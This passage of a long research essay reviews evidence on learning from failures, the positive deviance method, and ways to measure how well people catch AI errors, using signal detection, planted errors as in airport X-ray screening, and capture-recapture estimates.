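However, the test that produced these results may have a flaw. People guess which of two symbols stands for an animal, hear whether they were right, and later say which symbol stands for a non-living object. Someone who ignores the feedback and sticks with their first guess will choose the correct symbol for the object if that guess was right and the wrong one if it wasn't. The scores can therefore differ even if both groups learned the same amount. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* makes this objection and describes an experiment that produced the same gap without any feedback. *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently...”* accepts that sticking with a first guess explains the gap in some versions of the test but denies that it explains the original results.

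People may be able to learn from their own mistakes, but it is easier to defend the claim that they can learn from someone else's. In *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) trained 59 experienced firefighters in incident command. One group studied cases in which commanders made errors with severe consequences, and the other studied the same cases without the errors. The researchers report "some support" for the idea that other people's errors teach more than their successes.

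### Rockets and a flaw in the method

The best-known evidence that failure teaches more than success comes from organisations. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared the effects of past successes and failures on rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

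These results may come partly from the statistical method. Researchers in this field often predict the outcome of each attempt from two running totals, one of past successes and one of past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which lists the rocket and surgeon studies among those that use this method, tested it on random data. Each simulated series had 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of failure every time, so earlier outcomes could not affect later ones. The method still usually produced a statistically significant result in which past failures seemed to improve performance and past successes seemed to harm it.

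Between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of past successes goes up with each success. The stretch always ends with a failure, so the failure comes when the success total is at its highest for that stretch, which makes successes look harmful. The failure total then goes up by one and a new stretch of successes begins, which makes failures look helpful.

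*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then examines liver transplants in the United States. When the researchers used running totals of past outcomes, transplant centres appeared to learn a great deal from deaths, but random outcomes produced an effect about twice as strong. The apparent learning vanished when they looked only at the previous operation. If a patient had died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a normal risk of around 1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

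This doesn't disprove the rocket study, because Madsen and Desai's model differed in its details and the flaw may have affected it less. The flaw also doesn't readily explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, since it makes failures look helpful. But running totals can also make chance results look significant, so the surgeon study calls for some caution too. This evidence gives little reason to believe that organisations learn reliably just by having more failures or successes.

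### Comparing catches with misses

Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the case for Safety-II with a story from the Second World War. The Allies wanted to armour their bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues compare the places without holes to the safe flights that nobody studies. But the returning bombers were the successes, and studying them alone had led to the wrong answer. Wald corrected it by thinking about the failures.

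The same mistake is easy to make with AI errors. Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong drafts of medical notes and catch 40. Suppose also that researchers know about two habits, reading the draft to the end and comparing its drugs with the patient's own list. The numbers below are invented.

| Habit | Present in the 40 catches | Present in the 60 misses | Catch rate with the habit | Catch rate without it |
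|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading to the end | 38 (95%) | 57 (95%) | 40% | 40% |
| Comparing the drugs | 24 (60%) | 12 (20%) | 67% | 25% |

Nearly everyone read to the end, whether they caught an error or missed it, and doing so made no difference. Comparing the drugs was far more useful, though it was less common than reading to the end among people who caught an error. A researcher who studied only the catches would therefore recommend reading to the end.

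Studying only the misses can mislead in the same way. In this example, 80% of the reviewers who missed an error had not compared the drugs, which makes skipping the comparison look like the cause. But skipping it would not explain the misses if 80% of the reviewers who caught an error had also done so. A habit matters only if it is more common in one group than in the other, so researchers need to study both groups.

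They also need cases in which the AI was right, because reviewers who compare the drugs might delete more correct entries as well, for example if the patient's list is out of date. Even a clear difference between catches and misses may not show what caused it, since the reviewers who compared the drugs may have had more time or known the patient better. Only a trial in which some reviewers start comparing the drugs and others don't can show whether the comparison itself helps.

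Researchers can compare successes with failures only if they can find the failures. KC and colleagues cite Denrell's 2003 work on this problem, which suggests that organisations see too few failures and so draw the wrong conclusions. If companies that take a big gamble either flourish or go bankrupt, a survey of the survivors will make gambling look wise. Similarly, a reviewer who skims AI drafts and deletes the absurd errors may look skilled if nobody discovers the plausible errors they missed.

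The misses that people later discover may also be unusual, and the habits behind them may differ from those behind the misses nobody noticed. Researchers can avoid this problem by using cases with known errors, as the experiments on wrong AI advice did.

It also helps to judge a person's actions separately from their outcomes. Holbrook and colleagues found that existing schemes for classifying the behaviour of pilots and controllers tend to treat any behaviour with a good outcome as good. In a study of AI errors, this would mean praising someone who deleted a false sentence only to shorten a note.

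### Near misses that look like successes

Studying successes can even do harm if some of them were lucky escapes. KC and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dillon and Tinsley as evidence that organisations often fail to learn from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that when an error does no harm, people tend to treat the event as a success, and may then take more risk because the danger seems smaller than they had thought.

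University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes a case Desai used to illustrate the rocket study. During a flight of the space shuttle Atlantis, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went ahead as planned, and NASA treated it as a success and did little to follow up, although nobody had stopped the insulation from doing worse damage. Insulation later broke off the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew of seven. Investigators then held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

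Real catches can make people complacent too. A clinic whose doctors correct many AI drafts may take this as proof that its checks work, even though it doesn't know how many errors the doctors miss. If a doctor corrects 20 errors a month instead of 10, the clinic may be safer, or the AI may be making more errors and twice as many may be getting through.

### What this predicts for AI catches

None of these studies involved AI, so what follows is inference. The soldiers' results suggest that reviewers would gain something from discussing their catches as well as their misses, since people seldom ask why something went well. There is little reason to think that discussing catches alone would work better. The firefighter experiment, which came closest to comparing the two in workplace training, somewhat favored learning from errors.

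However, that experiment may be weaker evidence against studying AI catches than it seems. The firefighters who studied successes read about incidents in which nobody made an error, whereas an account of an AI catch always includes an error by the AI. It can show a trainee what the error looked like, as an account of a miss would, and also how someone noticed it. Catches may therefore be better teaching material than successes in general, though no experiment has tested this.

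Reviewers will probably learn more easily from a miss if it was a colleague's and they see the right answer beside it. The surgeon study and the experiments by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach both suggest this, although each has weaknesses. A hospital could easily follow this advice by removing names from its examples. It would still have to tell reviewers about their own misses sometimes, or they couldn't know how often they were wrong.

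Learning from successes or failures depends on someone finding out what the right answer was. Ellis and Davidi limit their conclusions to tasks where people get clear feedback or can judge their own success. The soldiers they studied knew whether they had reached each point on the route. Reviewers of AI output often lack such feedback, and if a reviewer overrode a correct output and everyone believed it was a catch, they would learn the wrong lesson.

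The most useful example for training would therefore show the same wrong output caught by one person and missed by another, along with the correct version. The Seoul note with the imaginary splint could provide such an example. To learn from it, the researchers would also have needed to know how some physicians caught the error and whether they would catch the next error.

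## The positive deviance method and its results so far

Positive deviance is a method of learning from people who do unusually well with ordinary resources. Aid workers first used it to reduce malnutrition in Vietnamese villages, and health researchers later adapted it for hospitals. Its best-known results are impressive, but the evidence for them is weaker than many accounts suggest. Few researchers have completed every step of the method, and nobody appears to have published a study that applies it to people who catch AI errors.

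### Shrimps and crabs

Marian Zeitlin, a nutrition professor at Tufts University, wanted to know why some children in poor households were better nourished than their neighbours. Jerry and Monique Sternin were the first to build an aid programme around this question, after moving to Hanoi in December 1990 so that Jerry could open an office for the charity Save the Children. *Combating Malnutrition in the Land of a Thousand Rice Fields* (Singhal, Sternin and Durá, 2009) reports that a government official gave Jerry six months to show results or lose the right to stay.

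Volunteers weighed about 2,000 children under three in four villages and found that 64% were malnourished. Villagers then visited six very poor families in each village whose children were nevertheless well nourished. The parents were adding sweet potato greens and tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies to their children's meals. Anyone could gather these foods, but most villagers thought them unsuitable for young children. The families also fed their children three or four times a day instead of the usual two, and washed the children's hands before and after meals.

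The Sternins expected people to resist being told what to do, so the programme had them practise instead. For two weeks, parents of malnourished children gathered the foods, cooked them together and plotted their children's weight on a chart. The programme later spread across Vietnam and, according to Singhal and colleagues, reached 2.2 million people.

### How far malnutrition fell

*Research in action* (Bradley, Curry and colleagues, 2009), the paper that adapted the method for hospitals, reports that the programme reduced childhood malnutrition by 75%. The article it cites, *The power of positive deviance* (Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues, 2004), reports a narrower result, a 74% fall in severe malnutrition among children under three who took part. Singhal and colleagues put the fall in malnutrition at 85% after the two-year pilot.

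Marsh and colleagues, who include both Sternins, concede that the early evaluations were too weakly designed to show that the programme caused the improvement. Children who join a programme at their thinnest often regain some weight anyway, and Vietnam was growing richer at the time.

Some evidence suggests that the new habits lasted. *Sustained positive deviant child care practices and their effects on child growth* (Mackintosh and Marsh, 2002) describes a survey of 46 households three and four years after Save the Children had left. Younger siblings born after the programme were better nourished than children of the same age and sex elsewhere, but the sample was small and the villages may have differed in other ways.

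A randomised trial, however, found no significant difference in growth overall. Schroeder, Pachon and colleagues (2002), in *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children*, randomly chose six communes for the programme, matched them with six others, and followed 238 children for a year.

The programme did seem to help children who were malnourished at the start and no more than 15 months old. Over four months their weight for their age fell by 0.05 standard deviations relative to international norms, compared with 0.25 for similar children elsewhere. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the overall effect may have been too small to detect because fewer children than expected were malnourished and because the comparison children had been treated for worms. Both explanations are plausible, but a benefit found in only one subgroup is more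 likely to be due to chance than one found in the whole sample.

Later accounts made the trial sound more successful than it was. Marsh and colleagues, including Schroeder, wrote that the children in the programme "grew better", and Bradley and colleagues wrote of significant improvements in health. But Marsh and colleagues also reported that the children ate more and had fewer respiratory infections, so the programme may have had benefits that didn't show up in their growth.

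*Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* (Triatmaja, Mahmudiono and colleagues, 2023) pooled four controlled studies from different countries and found no significant difference on any of three measures of growth. Weight for age came closest, with an average benefit of 0.28 standard deviations and an uncertainty range from just below zero to 0.61. Results varied widely between the studies, so the method may work well in some places and not in others. A trial in rural Ethiopia, *Effectiveness of a positive deviance approach to improve mother’s nutritional knowledge*, reports higher weight for age and fewer underweight children. Positive deviance probably helps some malnourished children, but none of the controlled studies found anything close to a 75% reduction.

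### Four steps for hospitals

Bradley and colleagues turned the idea into a research method with four steps. Researchers first use reliable data to identify organisations that consistently perform exceptionally well. They then study these organisations in depth, mostly through visits and interviews, to form hypotheses about what makes them successful. Next, they test the hypotheses statistically in a larger, representative sample. Finally, they work with the people who will adopt the practices to spread those that pass the test.

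The third step guards against copying whatever successful people happen to do, such as reading to the end in the invented medical notes example.

Bradley and colleagues illustrate the method with their own work on heart attacks. In one common type, doctors have to reopen a blocked artery as soon as possible, often with a small balloon. Guidelines said doctors should do this within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of US patients received treatment that quickly, and the figure had barely improved for several years.

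The researchers searched a national registry and found about 35 hospitals whose median time over their last 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. They picked those that had improved most over the previous four years, since staff there could describe what had changed. After visiting 11 hospitals and conducting 122 interviews, they were finding no new hypotheses. They then surveyed 365 hospitals and found that five practices were associated with significantly faster treatment.

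| Hospital practice | Estimated minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Expecting the treatment team to arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of a page | 16 |
| Calling the team in while the patient is still in the ambulance, based on a heart tracing taken there | 15 |
| Summoning the whole team with a single call | 14 |
| Giving staff immediate feedback on their times | 9 |
| Letting emergency doctors call in the team without waiting for a cardiologist | 8 |

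These figures come from comparing hospitals, so they don't prove that a hospital would save 14 minutes by changing how it makes its calls. But the practices are specific, and most hospitals could try them without buying much.

The American College of Cardiology and its partners then ran a national campaign to promote the practices through a toolkit, online seminars and workshops. About 1,000 of the 1,400 US hospitals that offered the treatment signed up. By 2008 about 75% of patients were receiving treatment within 90 minutes, up from about half in 2005.

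The campaign doesn't account for all of the improvement. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, had begun to publish hospitals' results and offer modest payments for meeting targets, and treatment times improved throughout the industry. Patients at hospitals in the campaign were more likely to be treated promptly than patients elsewhere, but those hospitals had chosen to join and may have been keener to improve from the start.

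Bradley and colleagues also explain when the method is suitable. It requires a performance measure that people trust and some organisations that do consistently better than others. The best performers must be willing to share what they do, and researchers must be able to test the resulting ideas in a larger sample. The people meant to adopt the new practices must also care about improving. Heart-attack care met all these conditions.

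### Role models chosen by colleagues

In Vietnam, the villagers rather than outside researchers picked out the successful families and worked out what they did. Some hospitals have kept this community-led approach by having staff name their own role models. Its supporters believe people are more willing to copy a colleague than to obey an expert. Marsh and colleagues recommend finding four to six people who have done well against the odds, then checking that their habits are both uncommon and within everyone's reach.

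In *Using a Positive Deviance Approach to Influence the Culture of Patient Safety*, Sreeramoju, Dura and colleagues (2018) tested whether this approach would improve staff attitudes to preventing infections that patients catch in hospital. They ran the study at Parkland Memorial Hospital, an 800-bed public hospital in Dallas. They randomly chose three of six medical wards for the programme, which ran for nine months, and followed all six for another nine. Doctors didn't take part, because they moved between wards and could have carried the ideas with them.

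Hospital leaders promised staff that taking part was voluntary and that nobody would suffer for speaking freely. Researchers then held 54 sessions in break rooms and nursing stations, on day and night shifts, and put up boards and boxes for anonymous suggestions. They asked staff:

- how they recognised an infection that a patient had caught in hospital;
- how they protected themselves, patients and others from germs;
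- what stopped them from doing this all the time;
- whether they knew anyone who often overcame those obstacles with ease, and how that person did it;
- what ideas they had;
- what the first steps would be, and who would volunteer;
- who else needed to be involved.

About 110 staff took part, 77% of those in the three wards. They suggested more than 210 ideas and named 12 colleagues as role models. These 12 then joined ward managers and infection specialists in a group that chose which ideas to pursue. The whole programme took only 116.5 hours of staff contact.

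To measure safety culture, Sreeramoju and colleagues surveyed staff about teamwork, managers, speaking up and reporting mistakes. One question asked how often staff reported a mistake that somebody had caught and corrected before it caused an infection. The share of positive answers stayed at about 69% in the programme wards but fell from 79% to 75% in the control wards. This difference in trend was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the programme had an effect.

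There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The control wards' score was much better than the programme wards' at the start and was still better at the end. Only 32% of the control wards' staff answered the first survey, compared with 81% of those invited to the second, when their score dropped most. If the first respondents were the most enthusiastic staff, the score would have fallen as others responded, even if nobody's attitude had changed. The response rate in the programme wards stayed around 50%.

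The estimated monthly infection rate fell from 5.0 to 2.1 per 1,000 patient-days in the wards with the programme and from 4.8 to 2.8 in the control wards. The difference between the groups was not significant. The hospital was pressing all its wards to improve hand hygiene at the time, which probably explains much of the fall. With only three wards in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also couldn't show whether the 12 role models were any better at preventing infections, because they were chosen on the basis of their colleagues' opinions rather than a measured record.

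### How often researchers finish

*What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 articles on 22 projects. Most of the articles described how researchers had found the top performers and what those performers seemed to do. Only six tested the resulting ideas, mostly in a limited way, and six reported spreading them. Seven projects studied only top performers, with no comparison group. One project classed 40% of its sample as positive deviants, which is too large a share to be exceptional.

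The articles scored an average of 23% on a scale of research quality, and none scored above 50%. Projects that involved staff throughout tended to score lower, mainly because their write-ups gave little detail. The better studies generally came from outside researchers with large budgets, who involved staff mainly as interviewees. Baxter and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a good balance between the two approaches.

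A decade later, most studies still stopped before testing whether other people benefited from copying positive deviants. *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases* (Bouaddi, El badisy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies on conditions such as obesity and diabetes. All 26 identified positive deviants and 20 studied their behaviour, but only four measured what happened when other people tried the same things. One of the four tested a website that offered a list of habits from people who had lost weight. The website's users lost an average of 1.4 kg, while a control group gained 0.6 kg.

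According to Bouaddi and colleagues, only one of the studies completed every stage, from finding the top performers to measuring the effects. Its researchers identified clinics that were especially good at controlling patients' blood pressure and interviewed their leaders, who stressed careful and repeated measurement, prompt follow-up and cheap medicines taken once a day. After the researchers spread these practices through conferences, the share of patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 67% in 2013 to 74% in 2017, though other changes over those years could have contributed.

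Every study in this review that spread the practices reported good results. This is encouraging, but there were only a few such studies, and researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

*The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery* (Kassie, Eakin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 125 articles, warns that researchers who misidentify the top performers at the first step may spread the wrong practices. Twelve of the articles chose top performers by recommendation, which can favour people who are well liked, and six gave no clear criteria. Even a good measure can go out of date, since a hospital that led the rankings two years ago may be average by the time researchers visit. A top performer may also owe its results to more money or more experienced staff.

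Kassie and colleagues overstate the method's success in at least one place. They credit it with a drop in hospital infections from 4.8 to 2.8 per 1,000 patient-days, but this matches the result for Parkland's control wards, where nobody had used the method. They also cite a programme that lowered the number of reported medication errors. Staff could have made fewer errors or stopped reporting them, and a workplace that counted reported AI errors would have the same problem.

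### Software and AI at work

The closest study on workplace software is *Nurses' Use of Positive Deviance When Encountering Electronic Health Records-Related Unintended Consequences* (Bristol, Nibbelink and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 144 nurses about unintended problems caused by electronic health records. According to *A scoping review of rebel nurse leadership* (de Kok, Weggelaar-Jansen and colleagues, 2021), the survey included five open-ended questions about the nurses' experiences.

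In nursing research, however, "positive deviance" often means something different. De Kok and colleagues quote a definition of it as "intentional and honorable behavior" that departs from a norm and involves some risk to the person. By this definition, nurses who break a rule to help a patient are positive deviants, even if their results are no better than their colleagues'. A survey of such behaviour can suggest how people cope with bad software. It can't show which nurses are best at catching the software's errors, because a nurse who works around a computer's warning may be correcting a mistake or ignoring good advice.

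Research on office workers who use AI has come closer to the hospital method. In *Generative AI and Accounting*, Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the accounting firm KPMG analysed more than 1.4 million prompts written by 2,500 employees. Sweeney reports in *The Difference Between Sophisticated and Routine AI Users* that they compared the top 5% of users with the rest. According to CIO Dive, the best users framed problems clearly and went back and forth with the AI to improve its answers. Technical expertise and frequent use did not set them apart. KPMG is now turning the best users' behaviours into staff training.

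Hallman and colleagues found unusually good users in records of real work and described what they did, which corresponds to the first two steps of positive deviance. But they looked for sophisticated use rather than error catching, and a person can write excellent prompts and still accept a false answer. To find people who catch errors well, researchers would also need to know which of the AI's answers were wrong and what each employee did with them.

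### Whether AI review meets the conditions

Most workplaces can't yet meet the first condition, a trusted measure. The heart-attack researchers could look up treatment times in a registry. Someone studying AI-drafted notes would need the original drafts, the final versions and a reliable judgement of what was wrong, and many organisations delete the drafts or never check them. Bradley and colleagues say positive deviance studies are difficult where such data don't exist, and give falls among elderly hospital patients as an example. An employer could create the data by planting known errors among the cases people review.

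It is also unclear whether some reviewers are consistently better than others. The used-car experiment found no sign of this, but it showed each person only a handful of wrong verdicts. In the heart-attack study, by contrast, each hospital had kept its median time within the target over 50 cases.

The errors must also be hard enough that few people catch them. Marsh and colleagues say the method typically needs behaviour found in 1–10% of people, because rarer examples are expensive to find and people learn little from more common ones. Five of the six Seoul physicians removed the imaginary splint, so catching that error was normal. A subtle omission that only one reviewer in 20 notices would be a better subject.

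Openness is easier to achieve. Colleagues in one hospital or company have little reason to hide how they check AI output if they trust their managers. Parkland's promise that nobody would suffer for speaking freely would matter here too, because someone good at catching errors may be breaking a rule, for example by keeping private notes or ignoring a target for speed. De Kok and colleagues cite research showing that nurses who deviate in this way often try to keep their managers from noticing. Rival companies may be less willing to share, although KPMG has published some of its findings.

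Researchers should be able to test ideas in a larger sample where many sites use the same AI tool. But a supplier can change the model during the study, so a habit that used to catch errors may no longer help much. The practices that sped up heart-attack treatment didn't depend on a product that changed every few months.

People who review AI output have mixed incentives to catch more errors. Doctors and journalists put their names to the result, and the EU's AI Act will legally require some employers to provide effective oversight. But many people use AI to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. They are more likely to adopt a habit that takes a few seconds, such as comparing a drug list, than one that requires rereading the whole record.

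Some AI errors don't require people to change their behaviour. *Improving Peer Relationships Through Positive Deviance Practices* restricts the method to problems that are not purely technical. If an AI scribe keeps confusing a patient's medical history with that of a spouse, its maker may be able to fix the fault for everyone, which would be better than teaching thousands of doctors to spot it.

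Some good catchers may also succeed because they have information their peers lack, which means they aren't working with the same resources. A pharmacist can't see what a nurse notices at the bedside, but can learn when to phone the ward and ask.

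## Measuring who catches errors well

Counting each person's catches is the simplest way to choose people for a positive deviance study of AI errors, but the count also goes up if someone overrides the AI more often, sees more errors or gets easier ones. With small numbers, luck can put an ordinary reviewer at the top. Researchers can deal with all of these problems, but only with more data than most workplaces collect.

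### Why counting catches misleads

Suppose two people review the same 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 80 | 260 |
| Catches (wrong recommendations overridden) | 50 | 60 |
| False overrides (right recommendations overridden) | 30 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 60% |
| False override rate | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.83 | 1.02 |

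B catches more errors, and at a higher rate, but does far more damage. If every false override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, A leaves 80 errors (50 missed and 30 new), while B leaves 240, more than there would be with no review.

The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion, and that wrong ones arouse more on average. In its simplest form, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. A reviewer overrides whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discrimination:

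d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This makes d′ 0 − (−1.83) = 1.83 for A and 0.25 − (−0.76) ≈ 1.02 for B. If the theory's assumptions hold and A became as ready to override as B, A would catch about 86 of the 100 errors, compared with B's 60.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied this theory to the oversight of AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) then used it to analyze more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer of their own, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong one. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.4,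 so people were mostly sticking to their first answer.

The used-car experiment gives similar figures. Participants overrode 30.5% of the AI's verdicts, and Mishra and colleagues report that about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Participants in both groups were poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Going by the two rates in each group, d′ was about 0.31 for people who saw only the overall verdict and 0.38 for those who saw all the extra information.

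People who are good at the underlying task aren't necessarily good at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In five of the datasets, people who did better without AI also did better with it, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences in how high and low performers used the advice.

The formula fails when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so a reviewer who catches five errors out of five scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

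### What mistakes and time cost

The reviewer with the lower d′ is sometimes the better one to employ, because d′ ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. If we ignore the time they take, B is better than A only when a miss does more than 17 times as much harm as a false override. That could be true of a missed drug allergy, but hardly of a clumsy sentence.

Suppose a miss costs $100, a false override $10 and a minute of reviewing $1. A's mistakes then cost $5,300 and B's $6,000. If A spends two minutes on each recommendation and B spends one, the totals become $7,300 and $7,000, so B costs slightly less. With no review, the AI's errors would cost $10,000.

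Costs also determine how suspicious a reviewer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best threshold for overriding the AI, based on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. With the costs above, a reviewer should override any recommendation that has more than a one in 11 chance of being wrong. Reviewer A waits for much stronger evidence. By overriding sooner, A could catch more than 80 errors while making about 175 false overrides, which would cut the cost of A's mistakes to about $3,400.

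A and B therefore need different help. A manager could improve A's results just by explaining the consequences of missed errors. B's threshold is already close to the best one, so B has to get better at recognising errors.

### Finding out which outputs were wrong

Calculating these figures requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Sometimes later events reveal an error, as when a patient returns with an illness that an AI had ruled out. But overriding an AI can hide whether it was wrong. If a judge rejects an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have come back to court, so researchers who study bail have to estimate this statistically.

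Experts can also recheck the work, preferably without knowing what the AI advised or what the reviewer decided. The experts in the used-car experiment set the right answers without seeing the AI's verdicts. Rechecking only the overrides would reveal the catches and false overrides but none of the misses, so experts must check some accepted outputs too. Finding misses this way is slow. Reviewer A accepted 920 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, so an expert who rechecked 100 of those at random would find only about five misses. Experts may also disagree with one another, as the physicians who rated the Seoul notes often did.

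Planting known errors avoids most of this work. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, in which some candidates check a draft that contains planted errors. When the researchers told the AI to state a falsehood, it refused all five times, and its explanations sometimes revealed the plan. They now use a program to insert the errors after the AI has replied. The errors are additions unsupported by the source and omissions of important points, both common in machine-written summaries. The draft also includes true but surprising statements, so a candidate who changes everything that looks odd will score badly.

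So far Peh and colleagues have published results only for simulated candidates. When they gave the AI a faulty draft together with its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A candidate in this kind of test could therefore score well by handing the checking back to the AI. That might be a habit worth copying at work, but researchers would need to know that the person had done it.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

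Many airports already plant errors in live work. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. This usually happens for 1–4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether it was planted. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added picture.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied how many of these planted images it takes to measure a screener's skill. They analysed about 1.2 million that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance.

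The usual minimum reliability for a first rough assessment is 0.7. Reaching it took 93 images per screener in the first half-year of the study and 189 in the last. For scores that affect someone's job, specialists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many.

The numbers rose because screeners' scores rose. Once the average screener detected about 90% of the planted images, most scores were so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguished one screener from another. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

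Measuring how well people catch errors in AI output would probably take a similarly long time. A doctor who checks 100 drafts a week, three of them with planted errors, would take 31 weeks to see 93 planted errors. The number needed could be quite different in medicine, since it depends on how much doctors differ in skill and how hard the errors are to catch.

Scores on planted images predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle weapons or other banned items past the screeners, who found 79% of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled objects, so a test with planted errors may rank people correctly but overstate how well they all catch real errors.

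The airport's data also had no usable false alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. So Buser and colleagues could measure catch rates but not d′.

Planted errors have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, an error planted in an AI draft might stand out because its style doesn't match the sentences around it.

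### Side effects and ethics

Planting errors changes how people work, sometimes for the better. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so frequent planted threats can keep screeners alert, and the immediate feedback may motivate them. Like the scores from the experiments on wrong advice, these scores may therefore overstate how well people catch errors in everyday work. A screener may also relax at the wrong moment, assuming that a bag is safe once the system has shown that it contains no planted image.

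Scores can have serious consequences for staff. European rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a set score, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their results. If the scores are unreliable, some people will lose out because of bad luck.

Planting an error in a live medical record is riskier than planting an image of a gun on a screen, because a planted overdose could reach a patient. A hospital that planted errors in live drafts would need software to remove every one before anyone could act on it, even if the reviewer had approved the draft. Using copies of old cases would be safer, although reviewers may try harder when they know it is an exercise.

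Managers should tell staff in advance that they plant errors and how they will use the scores, just as the airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time and may make them distrust a good tool. If the false override rate rises after an employer starts planting errors, the test may be doing more harm than good.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

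Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. An organisation can estimate how many real errors get through by having two people review the same outputs separately and comparing what they find. Biologists estimate wild animal numbers similarly, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted this method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

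Suppose that in a new batch of drafts, A finds 30 errors and B finds 24, with 12 on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B also finds 40% of all the errors, then B's 24 are 40% of the total, which makes the total 60 (30 × 24 / 12). Together they found 42 different errors, which leaves about 18 that neither found. El Emam and Laitenberger studied this method for two inspectors in software, where the estimate can help a team decide whether to inspect the work again.

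The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With nine shared errors instead of 12, the estimated total would be 80. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) also noted that few studies had checked such estimates against the actual number of remaining faults.

A bigger problem is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the batch also contains 40 omissions that neither A nor B would ever notice. A still finds 30 errors, B still finds 24 and they still share 12, so the estimate remains 60. The true total is 100, and the reviewers have missed 58 errors rather than the estimated 18. Errors that are difficult but not impossible for both reviewers also make the estimate too low, though by less, because both lists then contain mostly easy errors.

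Evidence from Berger and colleagues suggests this is likely with AI. They combined people's past answers to test a rule under which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was right only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person was right 71% of the time. The cases the AI got wrong seem to have been hard for people too.

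Reviewers who discuss the drafts will catch more of the same errors, which also makes the estimate too low. If one concentrates on drug doses and the other on dates, their catches will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. For AI drafts, it is probably best to treat the estimate as a minimum unless the reviewers clearly look for different things.

### Luck

Suppose 200 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 40%, and each sees 20 errors. On average they catch eight, but by chance one or two will catch at least 14 and score 70% or more. A researcher who interviewed these top scorers might hear a convincing account of how they work, even though they are no better than the other reviewers. If each reviewer saw 100 errors instead, the luckiest of the 200 would probably score only a little over 50%.

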